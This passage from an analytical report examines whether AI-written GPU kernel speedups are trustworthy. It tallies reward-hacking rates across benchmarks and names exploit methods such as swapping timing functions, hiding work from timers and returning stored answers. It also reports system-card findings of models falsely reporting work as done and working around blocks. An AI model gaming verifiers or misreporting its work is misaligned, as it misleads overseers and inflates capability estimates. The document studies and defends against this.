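NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, released in March 2026, provides some of the most detailed counts. It has 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models. Lin and colleagues had AI agents optimize the reference code over several rounds to produce strong baselines for scoring. Automatic checks and a reviewing language model rejected 589 of the agents' submissions, or 14.5 percent, which implies a total of about 4,060.

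| What the exploit falsified | Method | Submissions rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Calculating with fewer bits | 259 | 6.4% |
| The clock | Replacing timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
| The clock | Hiding work from the timer | 100 | 2.5% |
| Amount of computation | Returning a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% |
| Various | Three rarer methods | 29 | 0.7% |
| Total | | 589 | 14.5% |

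These are shares of submissions, not of tasks or final results. NVIDIA discarded the rejected kernels, so they didn't inflate any score. The counts show how often one system tried to cheat under fairly close supervision, and how wrong its scores might have been with a weaker verifier.

A second set of figures comes from GSO, a benchmark on which AI systems try to speed up real software libraries. Its tasks are similar to kernel optimization but aren't limited to GPU kernels. A model succeeds if its change passes the correctness tests and achieves at least 95 percent of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, built a detector that gives GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and written criteria for cheating. GPT-5 produces several independent verdicts, and the detector uses the majority.

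On average, the detector flagged 30 percent of the models' solutions as hacks. Flagged solutions that passed the correctness tests made up 18 percent of attempts, reaching 30 percent for OpenAI's o3. In one case, Gemini sped up a data-checking library by deleting untested code that let users save certain objects to disk. Shetty and Jain found that most hacks were too crude to match an expert's speedup, so only 1 to 5 percent passed the benchmark's full standard. Even so, adjusting for them moved o3 from second place to sixth.

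Shetty and Jain tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of cases it flagged. This should have reduced false positives, but it couldn't reveal hacks that the detector had missed. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

The rate was lower in public competitions. On KernelBot, a platform whose scoring code is public, people and coding agents compete to write fast kernels. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* that 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45 percent) to three competitions for AMD chips were hacks. That was before the team added its new defences.

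Averaging these rates wouldn't give a meaningful general estimate of cheating, because they cover different models and tasks and count different things. They also understate the danger for published results. A successful exploit usually beats every legitimate kernel for the same task, so exploits can be rare among submissions and still make up many of the winners.

### Which acts count as cheating

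The largest category in NVIDIA's table, reduced precision, is also the most debatable. Neural networks often work well with lower precision, and engineers routinely use it to save time. Lin and colleagues allow it when a kernel keeps the required input and output formats and its results stay within tight error limits. If none of the 259 precision cases counted as cheating, the rejection rate would fall from 14.5 to about 8 percent.

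Zhong and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tested attacks on KernelBench. They counted an attack as successful only if it produced a reported speedup of at least 12x. They chose 12x over 10x because a few submissions with speedups between those values had used a less precise number format, which they considered arguably legitimate.

Intentions are even harder to judge than precision. In one GSO task, a library can fetch rows from a table about 100 times faster when the requested row numbers are consecutive. The human expert's code checks every number to confirm that they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5's code checks only the first, middle and last, which is faster but occasionally returns the wrong rows. Shetty and Jain classify this as a hack, though a careless programmer could have made the same mistake in good faith. They acknowledge that what counts as reward hacking can be surprisingly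 unclear.

A more useful question for a forecaster may be whether people who rely on the code would accept the change if they knew about it. Many users would accept lower precision, almost all would welcome the diagonal-matrix shortcut, and none would accept a library that returns the wrong rows. Answering the question requires reading the code but not deciding what the model intended.

### What a few false speedups do to an average

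Suppose that a fraction q of the tasks on a benchmark show a false speedup of F, and that the AI system achieved nothing on the rest, which all have a speedup of 1. The averages are then

ordinary mean = 1 + q(F − 1)

geometric mean = F^q

Suppose a system runs every task in a 200-task benchmark at baseline speed but tricks the checker into reporting a speedup of 100 on ten of them. Its ordinary mean speedup would be 1 + 0.05 × 99 = 5.95, and its geometric mean would be 100^0.05 = 1.26. The median would still be 1, and the highest speedup would be 100.

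If the false speedups were 1,000 instead, the ordinary mean would rise to about 51 but the geometric mean only to 1.41. Peaks and ordinary means are therefore the least reliable, because a single exploit can produce a peak and a few exploits can account for almost all of an ordinary mean. Sakana's results followed this pattern, with peaks in the hundreds and a median that needed far less correction.

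Many small exploits can raise the geometric mean as much as a few huge ones. A false speedup of 2 on a third of the tasks also gives a geometric mean of 1.26. Reduced precision could easily produce this pattern, and no single result would look suspicious. The median would be harder to distort, since false results alone can't determine it until they affect about half of the tasks.

The same arithmetic can also be used as evidence against the sceptics' view. If large exploits alone had produced the geometric mean speedup of 2.01 in METR's 2025 study, about a fifth of the tasks would have had to show a false 30-fold speedup, the highest in the study, and the rest no speedup at all. But nearly all of the tasks showed some gain. Small exploits on nearly every task could explain that, but the verifier would have had to fail much more generally.

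### How well the defences work

People who trust recent speedups can reply that the Sakana episode is old and that verifiers have improved. The exploit in that episode, which relied on leftover memory, is easy to block. According to *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026), its verifier keeps the reference output in memory until it has finished checking the new kernel, so the new kernel can't be given the same block of memory. NVIDIA prepares its reference outputs separately and passes them to the process that tests the new kernel. Lin and colleagues do not include leftover memory in their list of exploits.

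Current verifiers also look for tampering with the timing functions, change the inputs between runs and inspect the code before running it. Most entries in Dumoulin's November 2026 table of recent kernel systems include some safeguard, but the safeguards vary a great deal. Recursive combined an automatic detector with audits by people and AI, while Kevin-32B simply gave no reward for kernels that used PyTorch or lacked CUDA code. The entry for Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is blank. Readers therefore can't assume that two published speedups passed similar checks.

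KernelGuard, the defence that Baslak and colleagues added to KernelBot, combines fixed rules, a check for physically impossible speeds, and a language model that looks for new exploits. When the model flags one with high confidence, the team adds a fixed rule to catch it. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45 percent to 0.37 percent, or 152 of 40,998. These figures compare earlier submissions with later ones, so participants may also have changed their behaviour for other reasons. The figures also leave out any hacks that nobody recognized.

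Zhong and colleagues tested a way to find exploits before anyone uses them. One AI agent attacks the verifier, a second patches each flaw the first finds, and a third step confirms that an honest solution still passes. They ran this process on KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks, using Gemini 3 Flash for both the attacks and the patches. They then had stronger models attack the patched verifier on one of the tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received descriptions of known exploits, its attack success rate fell from 62 percent on the original verifier to 0 on the patched one. Without these descriptions, its rate fell from 76 percent to 0, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 61 percent to 0.

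The attacking agent was still finding new exploits when the researchers stopped after 14 rounds, even though the patched verifier had resisted all of the test attacks since round eight. The patches had also become so strict that the final version rejected every honest kernel in the test. After the team relaxed some of the new rules, the verifier accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest attempts and 92 percent of Claude's. A verifier that is too strict can therefore make AI systems look less capable than they are.

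Zhong and colleagues set their threshold at 12, so the 0 percent figure also doesn't show how many attacks produced a false speedup of 3 or 8. Checks for physically impossible speeds have a similar gap. They flag any kernel that appears to run faster than the hardware limit, but ordinary reference code can be so much slower than that limit that even a large false speedup stays within it. Lin and colleagues found that a kernel can run 10 times as fast as PyTorch and still be more than 10 times slower than the limit. On such a task, an exploit could show a speedup of 100 without failing the check. A result beyond the limit doesn't prove cheating either, because the calculation ignores shortcuts that depend on the values in the data.

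The remaining exploits are hard to count because the verifier missed them. The best estimates come from later audits of winning kernels. Zhang and colleagues examined 453 that had passed their stricter version of KernelBench and confirmed six more hacks, or 1.3 percent. If all six had shown a false 100-fold speedup, they would have raised the group's geometric mean by about 6 percent and more than doubled an arithmetic mean that would otherwise have been 1. But the study allowed only five attempts per task, and a system that tries hundreds or thousands of kernels has many more chances to find any remaining flaws.

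Automatic reviewers help catch exploits, but they make mistakes. The three language-model reviewers that Lange and colleagues built for robust-kbench were 73 to 82 percent accurate at recognizing ordinary errors, such as code that would not compile or gave wrong numbers. Newer models are probably better, but a deliberate or heavily disguised exploit is harder to recognize than an ordinary bug. NVIDIA still has a person review every kernel before it becomes a new scoring baseline, because new exploits keep appearing.

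## The view that real speedups say little about the pace of research

Some people would not treat kernel speedups as a measure of research automation even if every verifier worked perfectly and every reported speedup were genuine. They accept that AI systems now write fast kernels, but they regard this as one well-defined job among many. They argue that much of the rest of AI research has no clear goal and no quick way to score the result.

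### What METR's study left out

METR raised many of these objections to its own 2025 study, in which AI agents roughly doubled the speed of KernelBench code. The agents started from plain PyTorch, which METR considered much easier to improve than tuned CUDA and more typical of small research groups than of large-scale applications. Every task ran on a single GPU, but the largest models run on many, so their engineers also have to manage communication between chips. The tasks covered only inference (running a finished model) and left out the backward pass that training requires. METR also excluded 20 other KernelBench tasks that would have required agents to navigate a large codebase.

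No people attempted the same tasks, so the study can't show whether a skilled engineer would have reached a speedup of 2 or 20. METR could compare only the effort involved. It guessed that a leading AI company spends about five engineer-years optimizing inference for each model architecture, or about 100,000 times the resources METR's agents used. That ratio is roughly right, since 100,000 times the agents' $35 per task is $3.5 million, or $700,000 per engineer-year, a plausible cost for a specialist at such a company.

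The kernels also fell short of the best human work. METR's agents never produced anything as novel or sophisticated as FlashAttention 2, a fast attention kernel for Transformers, and they failed when METR asked them to adapt it to new constraints. Employees of several leading companies privately agreed that the agents were not close to improving on what those companies already had.

Some of these caveats are now weaker. Google's MaxKernel has beaten human-written production kernels, and AlphaEvolve has sped up a kernel used in training, so gains are no longer limited to slow starting code or inference tasks. The caveat about scope still applies, because writing a fast kernel is only part of a kernel engineer's job, and kernel engineering is a small part of AI research.

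### Why passing the test stopped mattering

Anthropic's kernel test is an example of how a result can lose its value as evidence. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, requires it to judge whether each new model can automate AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation roughly doubles the pace of progress.

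Anthropic first used a set of automated tasks, including one on kernels, to rule out that a model could automate research. A model that couldn't speed up a kernel or a small training run almost certainly couldn't do so. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model and its immediate predecessors exceeded the human thresholds on all but one of the tasks, so the tasks could no longer show that the models were unable to automate research.

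On the kernel task, Anthropic equates a 4× speedup with one hour of human work, 200× with eight hours, and 300× with forty hours. Mythos Preview's best speedup was 399×, which is above the forty-hour level. Forty hours is long for an automated test, but it is less than half a percent of the five engineer-years in METR's estimate.

Passing didn't show that the model could automate research either, because a test that rules out an ability when a model fails may do little to confirm it when a model passes. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 10 percent chance of being able to automate research, and any model with this ability would pass the kernel test. If half of the models without it also pass, a pass raises the forecaster's estimate to 18 percent. If 95 percent of them pass, the estimate rises to about 10.5 percent. A failure would reduce it to zero in both cases. Now that every recent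 model passes, forecasters learn almost nothing about research automation from another pass. Anthropic still published the scores to compare its models, but left them out of its verdict.

### How Anthropic reached its verdict

Anthropic decided in April 2026 that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. Its main reason was that staff had used the model heavily in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work.

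In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold. Anthropic didn't discuss the question with respondents afterward, but suspected that doing so would have lowered these numbers, as it had for the previous model. Respondents said the model's weaknesses included managing week-long tasks with unclear goals, understanding the organization's priorities and checking results. The survey is too small to support a precise estimate, and it concerned replacing entry-level staff, a much lower bar than replacing everyone.

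Anthropic also published examples of the model's failures, two of which involve performance work. In one, a user wanted a tutorial on applying GPU optimizations to a different kind of chip. The user kept finding errors, even after twice asking the model to check its facts. The tutorial's central argument didn't match how production models worked, and one of the functions it described didn't exist.

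In the other case, a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After finishing the optimization, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of which retimed identical code in the hope of a lucky reading. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. That 1.4 percent difference would hardly change a reported speedup. But a habit of treating noise as a result is a serious problem in research, and a verifier that checks only the code's output wouldn't catch it.

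Several Anthropic employees had worked full-time on such problems for months, and the company doubted that better elicitation would generally solve them. If the company is right, at least some of the gap between benchmark scores and research ability would remain even with better elicitation.

In the first weeks of use, staff also claimed that Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, the full timeline made it unclear who deserved the credit. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it followed up only positive claims and could have missed useful contributions that nobody had noticed.

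The verdict also depended on the pace of progress. Anthropic tracks its models with an index, adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI, that combines many benchmarks into one score. Around the release of Mythos Preview, the index was rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains and attributed the gains to human research done without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. It gave outside reviewers some further detail but considered the research too sensitive to publish, so most readers cannot check its most direct evidence.

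A model might also greatly speed up progress through a narrow skill, without replacing many researchers. This possibility matters most for kernels, since a system could be excellent at writing them and mediocre at everything else. Anthropic thought such a speedup unlikely by default, because companies already devote so much talent and computing to improving their models. The skill would have to be extreme and consistently useful in a core area of AI development, and Anthropic expected its staff would easily notice it.

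### Whether later models changed the verdict

Anthropic reached the same conclusion, for the same two reasons, in June and September. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic used Claude to look for mistakes in 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model. In 41 cases, the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. In 16, it had reported work as done or checked when it wasn't, and in nine, it had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one case, it searched for only one type of error and told a user that a software release looked healthy, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated.

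These mistakes help explain why people still have to supervise the model. They are weaker evidence of how far it is from replacing anyone, because even the most common one occurred in under 5 percent of uses and there is no comparable count for human staff. Anthropic's internal measures also suggested that AI was speeding up engineering execution more than research judgement.

By September, Anthropic had a test, CoBench, that resembled its engineers' work more closely. A model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer model scored below this. CoBench is also a test for ruling an ability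 out, so it will have the same weakness as the kernel task once models pass it.

Anthropic has become less sure of its verdict. In April, it was already less confident than it had been about any earlier model. In August, it said it was seeing signs of acceleration in models' ability to automate research and development, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In the September card, Anthropic attributes its lower confidence to these early signs and the loss of informative tests. It also describes Mythos 5.1's weaknesses compared with research staff as more modest than those of some earlier models.

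The capability index, by contrast, suggested that AI assistance had not begun to compound. If it had, each new model should have pulled further ahead of the old trend, but Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stayed about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic therefore concluded that the April jump was probably a one-time event. Many of the company's other indicators remain secret. Even METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, drew partly on a confidential supplement with results from Anthropic's internal monitoring.

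In November, METR still doubted that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but others objected to how Anthropic handled the question. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the new system card, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) titled one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". "Autonomy Threat Model 2" is Anthropic's term for the risks of automated research.

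### The argument from well-defined tasks

Anthropic said in April that it had trouble explaining the basis for its verdict, because the model did so well on tasks "well-defined and verifiable enough to serve as formal evaluations". Sceptics think this problem affects all benchmarks. A benchmark needs a fixed goal, a starting point and a way to score the result, and these also let an AI system improve by trial and error. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the work AI does best, and forecasters who treat them as a fair sample of research will overestimate how much research AI can do.

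Kernel optimization is an extreme case because it has a fixed goal and a fast automatic score. By contrast, a researcher who gets an odd result from a training run may not know whether it is a bug or a discovery. Finding out might take weeks of computing, and the researcher first has to decide whether the answer would be worth that much computing.

Outside tests support this distinction. METR found that Mythos 5.1 was much better than earlier Claude models at a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, which has a clear numerical score, but was still below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. METR suspected that feedback in much of AI research is sparser and more expensive than in most evaluations. It also thought that Anthropic might have trained the model specifically for tasks like the speedrun, which would make that score even less representative.

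In an April test by another outside partner, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and implement those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly for lack of time and partly because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The testers warned that even this task might be unusually easy to automate, because it was well-scoped and gave fairly fast feedback.

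A well-defined task can still be extremely hard. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so a sceptic could accept this achievement and still doubt the model's research judgement. But if sceptics classify each new success as well-defined after the fact, no result can count against their view, so they need to say in advance which tasks require judgement.

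### The reply that most research is incremental

Supporters of the kernel evidence reply with Anthropic's argument that most progress is incremental and that choosing goals is therefore a small part of research. Anthropic estimates that choosing goals makes up a single-digit percentage of the work, so if Claude did the rest, each researcher could direct far more work than before. Anthropic also suggests that models may acquire judgement, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked.

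Claude's record on open-ended work gives this reply some support. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days. But success in this case was easy to recognize, because the jobs would stop crashing, and Claude worked out the method without having to decide what was worth doing.

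Anthropic's test comparing models' suggested next steps in research sessions with the researchers' own choices comes closer to measuring judgement. Mythos Preview won 64 percent of comparisons where the researcher had gone wrong, but models won only about 20 percent where the researcher had chosen well. If every decision belonged to one of these groups and the 20 percent figure held for Mythos Preview, the model would win most comparisons only if researchers went wrong more than about two thirds of the time. The test doesn't measure how often they do, because Anthropic deliberately selected both groups. A random sample of decisions would be more informative, especially if people tried both suggestions and compared the results.

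The trend since April is another test of the disagreement. If well-defined steps make up most of research, progress should speed up when models get much better at them. Anthropic's best score on its kernel task rose from 190 with Opus 4.6 to 399 with Mythos Preview and 431 with Mythos 5, while the capability index jumped once and then returned to its old rate of growth. This fits the sceptics' view slightly better, but the company admits that its indicators would be slow to show a very recent acceleration. It also believes that AI use has been a key factor in keeping up the current rate of progress. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be contributing a great deal without any visible acceleration.

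The strongest evidence would come from projects where the AI system chose the question as well as the method. A company could give a group of agents and a team of researchers the same computing budget for several months, then have reviewers judge which results were worth building on without knowing which group produced them. Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors was an early step in this direction, but people still chose the problem.

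## How the choice of baseline changes the speedup

A reported speedup can mislead if the reference code was slow, even when the kernel is correct and the verifier times it properly. A kernel that runs in 2 milliseconds has a speedup of 5 over code that takes 10 milliseconds, but only 1.5 over code that takes 3. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup also depends on how fast its starting code was. Whoever builds a benchmark chooses the reference code, its settings and the size of its inputs, and these choices can affect the speedup as much as which AI model wrote the kernel.

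### Eager and compiled PyTorch

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, which uses a separate kernel for each operation. Users can instead turn on PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, which fuses operations where it can and generates new kernels. AI-written kernels also save much of their time through fusion, so a speedup over eager mode includes gains that users could have had without AI.

In *CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model trained to write kernels over as many as 200 rounds of testing and revision achieved a geometric mean speedup on KernelBench of 2.60 over eager PyTorch and 2.11 over compiled PyTorch. Claude Opus 4.5, in the same scaffold, reached 1.99 and 1.46. The ratio of Opus's two figures, 1.36, is the average speedup that the compiler alone achieved on the tasks Opus solved. Opus beat eager PyTorch on 90 percent of all tasks but compiled PyTorch on only 66 percent.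 *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports that trivial changes can slightly beat eager PyTorch but usually don't beat compiled PyTorch.

However, the compiled baseline isn't always the stricter one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) timed one set of AI-written kernels in *CUDA-L1* on an A100 chip against four versions of the reference code. One used a compiler mode that reduces overhead, and another used CUDA Graphs, which record a series of kernel launches and replay them together.

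| Baseline | Level 1 mean | Level 2 mean | Level 3 mean | Median, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 2.78 | 3.55 | 2.96 | 1.42 |
| Compiled | 3.04 | 2.91 | 1.98 | 1.72 |
| Compiled, reduced overhead | 3.38 | 3.00 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| CUDA Graphs | 3.18 | 2.84 | 2.06 | 1.20 |

On complete networks (Level 3), the same kernels' mean speedup fell from 2.96 to 1.62 with the strictest baseline. On single operations (Level 1), however, compiling the reference code made the AI's kernels look better. Ouyang and colleagues had seen this in the first KernelBench results, where DeepSeek R1 beat eager PyTorch on 12 percent of Level 1 tasks and compiled PyTorch on 38 percent. They explain that compiled code adds a small delay each time it runs, which matters when the operation takes very little time. Testers could avoid the problem by timing both versions of the reference code and using the faster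 one as the baseline for each task.

The CUDA-L1 speedups are less useful as a measure of ability because the model trained on the same KernelBench tasks it was scored on. This overlap doesn't affect the comparison between baselines.

Eager mode is still a common baseline. *Correct First, Fast Second*, a November 2026 study of a small code model, counts a task as solved if the kernel is correct and beats eager PyTorch. The difficulty of beating eager PyTorch also depends on the chip. *KernelBenchX* (2026) reports that 46.6 percent of correct AI-written kernels were slower than eager PyTorch. The share ranged from 18 percent on NVIDIA's A100 to 76 percent on its L20.

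### Matrix units and numerical precision

KernelBench's standard tasks use 32-bit numbers. Recent NVIDIA chips can multiply matrices of these numbers on their matrix units using TF32, a format with the same range but less precision. This makes large multiplications up to eight times faster, usually with little effect on a neural network's accuracy. PyTorch users can turn on TF32 with one line of code, but the original KernelBench baseline leaves it off. An AI system can therefore get a large speedup by turning on TF32 and calling NVIDIA's standard matrix library, without writing a better kernel than PyTorch's own.

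In one of CUDA Agent's showcase results, the system made a block of an image-recognition network run 3.59 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. It fused several operations and merged the normalization steps into the network's weights, which are ordinary engineering techniques, but it also turned on TF32 inside its own code. Unless the baseline also used TF32, some of the speedup came from that setting, and it can be hard to separate that part from the gains due to the other changes.

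The simplest remedy is to run the baseline and the optimized code at the same precision. *Deep Learning Compilers* (2026) does this when it compares eager and compiled PyTorch, running both at PyTorch's highest precision for 32-bit matrix multiplication. The problem doesn't occur on some older chips, such as the NVIDIA V100 used in *Correct First, Fast Second*. The V100's matrix units can't process 32-bit numbers, so the paper's baseline had no TF32 setting that could have been left off.

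### Tiny inputs

Launching a kernel takes a few microseconds, however little work it does. Suppose each launch takes 0.005 milliseconds and a program has three steps, each with 0.001 milliseconds of real work. Three kernels take 0.018 milliseconds, while a single kernel that does the same work takes 0.008, a speedup of 2.25. If the inputs were a thousand times larger, the work would take 3 milliseconds and combining the kernels would make the program only 0.3 percent faster.

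Launch overhead can also make a large improvement to a kernel look small. With the same numbers, a kernel that did one step's work in half the time would reduce the total from 0.006 to 0.0055 milliseconds, a speedup of 1.09.

The Scaling Intelligence Lab found that dozens of the original KernelBench tasks took only microseconds on an H100. In KernelBench v0.1, it aimed for a runtime of 1 to 15 milliseconds on every Level 1 and 2 task, enlarging the inputs of tasks that ran too quickly and shrinking those of tasks that ran too slowly. The runtime of square matrix multiplication rose from 0.347 to 3.81 milliseconds, and that of ReLU from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab also repaired tasks in which later steps cancelled out earlier ones, and added an option to draw test inputs from several random distributions. Speedups from before and after this update aren't comparable, even though both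 are KernelBench results.

### Naive and expert starting code

Some reference programs do far more work than the answer requires. In KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, the same legitimate shortcut, scaling each row, produced speedups of 13x in the first KernelBench study, 51x in Sakana AI's later one, 64x in CUDA-L1 and 73x in CUDA Agent, though the chips and baselines differed. The CUDA Agent speedup was measured against compiled PyTorch, so the compiler had not found the shortcut.

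Another task multiplies a matrix of 1,024 rows and 8,192 columns by a square matrix of weights, halves the result, adds up each row and rescales the sums. CUDA Agent's kernel adds up the weights first and then multiplies the input matrix by the totals. This gives the same answer with about 84 million arithmetic operations instead of the reference code's 137 billion, and it ran 24 times as fast as compiled PyTorch. The kernel is useful to anyone who has this exact program, but an engineer who needed the calculation would probably have simplified it too, so the speedup mostly measures waste in the reference code.

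Speedups are usually smaller when the baseline is expert code. *Kernel Forge* (2026) reports that its system, which optimizes operations taken from real model runs, achieved speedups of up to 2.83 over eager PyTorch. The largest speedups were often on operations that took little of the model's running time, while the operations that took the most time often already ran on mature code from PyTorch or the chip's maker. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent called AscendOptimizer achieved a geometric mean speedup of 1.19 on 127 operations from a code library for Huawei's Ascend chips. But gains over expert code can be larger, as with Google's speedup of 2.32 on eight production kernels.

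Even an expert baseline changes over time, because chip makers keep improving their libraries. If an update makes the reference code 1.4 times faster, a speedup of 2 falls to 1.43 even though the new kernel is unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore store the baseline times for each version of their benchmark and plan a tool for remeasuring them as the software changes.

### KernelBench-Verified

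In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues at Meta and Stanford measured how much of the speedup on KernelBench comes from a weak baseline and how much from weak tests. They gave the benchmark's 250 tasks to seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. Each model made five separate attempts at each task, without running or revising its code, and the fastest correct kernel counted. They ran all timings on an NVIDIA H200.

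The new baseline was still eager PyTorch, but with TF32 turned on. The new tests used four sets of inputs: the standard ones, which for most tasks are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the same numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel that failed on any of the four counted as wrong. The team left the input shapes unchanged because engineers legitimately tailor kernels to known sizes. Both of the team's automated reviewers flagged the same six kernels as hacks, but two of these turned out only to be tailored to known sizes.

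With the original baseline and tests, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup was 1.43. When both were changed, it fell to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. The other six models scored between 0.47 and 0.80. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53 percent of tasks, mostly those that spend their time moving data. One of its kernels fused the seven steps of an activation function called GELU, ran 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch and passed every test.

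Turning on TF32 and adding the new tests affected different kinds of task. On Level 2, TF32 lowered GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the tests then lowered it to 0.85. On Level 1, the tests lowered it from 1.37 to 1.17, and TF32 then lowered it to 0.90. TF32 speeds up only matrix multiplication and convolution. Many Level 1 tasks use neither, including simple operations such as ReLU, where exploits are easiest.

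| Tasks affected by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline only | 16 | 32 | 5 | 53 (21.2%) |
| The new tests only | 26 | 2 | 1 | 29 (11.6%) |
| Both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 (2.4%) |
| Neither | 58 | 61 | 43 | 162 (64.8%) |

These counts combine all seven models. A task counts as affected by the baseline if TF32 cut at least one model's speedup by half or more, and as affected by the tests if at least one model's kernel passed the old tests but failed a new one. The counts therefore don't mean that 11.6 percent of GPT-5.5's kernels were wrong, or that TF32 had no effect on the remaining tasks. Some kernels failed because they used formulas that lose accuracy with larger or smaller numbers, so not every failure was a hack.

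The most extreme failure was GPT-5.5's fake ReLU kernel, with its false speedup of 374. Multiplying the inputs by −1 exposed it at once.

The answer to three other Level 2 tasks is always zero, a problem that no correctness test could have caught. One of them replaces every positive number with zero and then every negative number with zero. GPT-5.5 returned zeros for all three and achieved speedups of 71, 34 and 235. Zhang and colleagues removed these tasks from the scores. Including them would have raised GPT-5.5's Level 2 speedup from 0.85 to about 0.98.

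### How far to trust the 0.88

KernelBench-Verified measured models' first drafts. An agent that can run its code, read the timings and try again usually does much better, as METR's results showed. In CUDA Agent's scaffold, Claude Opus 4.5 reached a speedup of 1.46 over compiled PyTorch, whereas the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored 0.57 and 0.60 in KernelBench-Verified. The two studies used different chips, baselines and tests, so the gap can't be attributed to iteration alone, but it does make 0.88 a poor estimate of what current agents can achieve.

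The TF32 baseline may also be too strict for kernels written in response to the standard prompt. A model that kept full 32-bit precision, as the task seemed to require, was compared with a lower-precision baseline. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalizes models for using NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication, though they see this as part of realistic benchmarking. NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench, by contrast, treated many unrequested reductions in precision as cheating. Both rules are defensible, but a fair comparison requires the kernel and the baseline to use the same precision.

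Zhang and colleagues ran such a comparison in BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch uses the matrix units by default. They told the models to optimize for BF16 and kept the four sets of inputs. GPT-5.5's speedup was 1.63 on Level 2 and 1.12 on Level 3, but still only 0.90 on Level 1. Four of the other six models also beat the baseline on Level 2. This is good evidence that the best models, even in a single turn, can write kernels that run faster than eager PyTorch's, at least where there are operations to fuse.

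The team's explanation is that matrix multiplication takes about half as long in BF16 as in TF32, so the data movement that fusion saves is a larger share of the total time. In one Level 2 task, GPT-5.5's speedup rose from 0.21 in TF32 to 1.70 in BF16. By the team's estimate, multiplication took 0.8 of the baseline's 0.95 milliseconds in TF32 and 0.4 of 0.55 in BF16. Eliminating all the other work would give a speedup of at most 1.19 in TF32 and 1.38 in BF16. The explanation therefore accounts for some improvement in BF16, but not for a kernel that ran almost five times slower than PyTorch in TF32. A mismatch in precision is a more likely cause.

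The BF16 average speedup of 1.63 leaves out failures, and GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5 percent of Level 2 tasks, compared with 99 percent before. Counting each failure as a speedup of 1 would reduce the average to about 1.5. Leaving out failures also means that a stricter test can raise the average. When the team allowed only a tenth as much numerical error in the 32-bit tasks, GPT-5.5's Level 1 speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because many of its slower kernels no longer counted as correct.

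Other choices favoured the models. The baseline was not compiled, and Zhang and colleagues expect that compiling it would have widened the gap on Levels 2 and 3. The correctness check used four fixed sets of inputs, which can't catch every error. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel with a speedup of 8.3 that matched numbers to the wrong rows and columns. It passed because the task averages about a billion random values, so the mistake hardly changed the result. The study covered only inference on one type of chip.

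### Checking a speedup against the hardware limit

The Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends a check that doesn't depend on any reference code. It compares a kernel's running time with the shortest time the chip could possibly need:

minimum time = the larger of (arithmetic operations / peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

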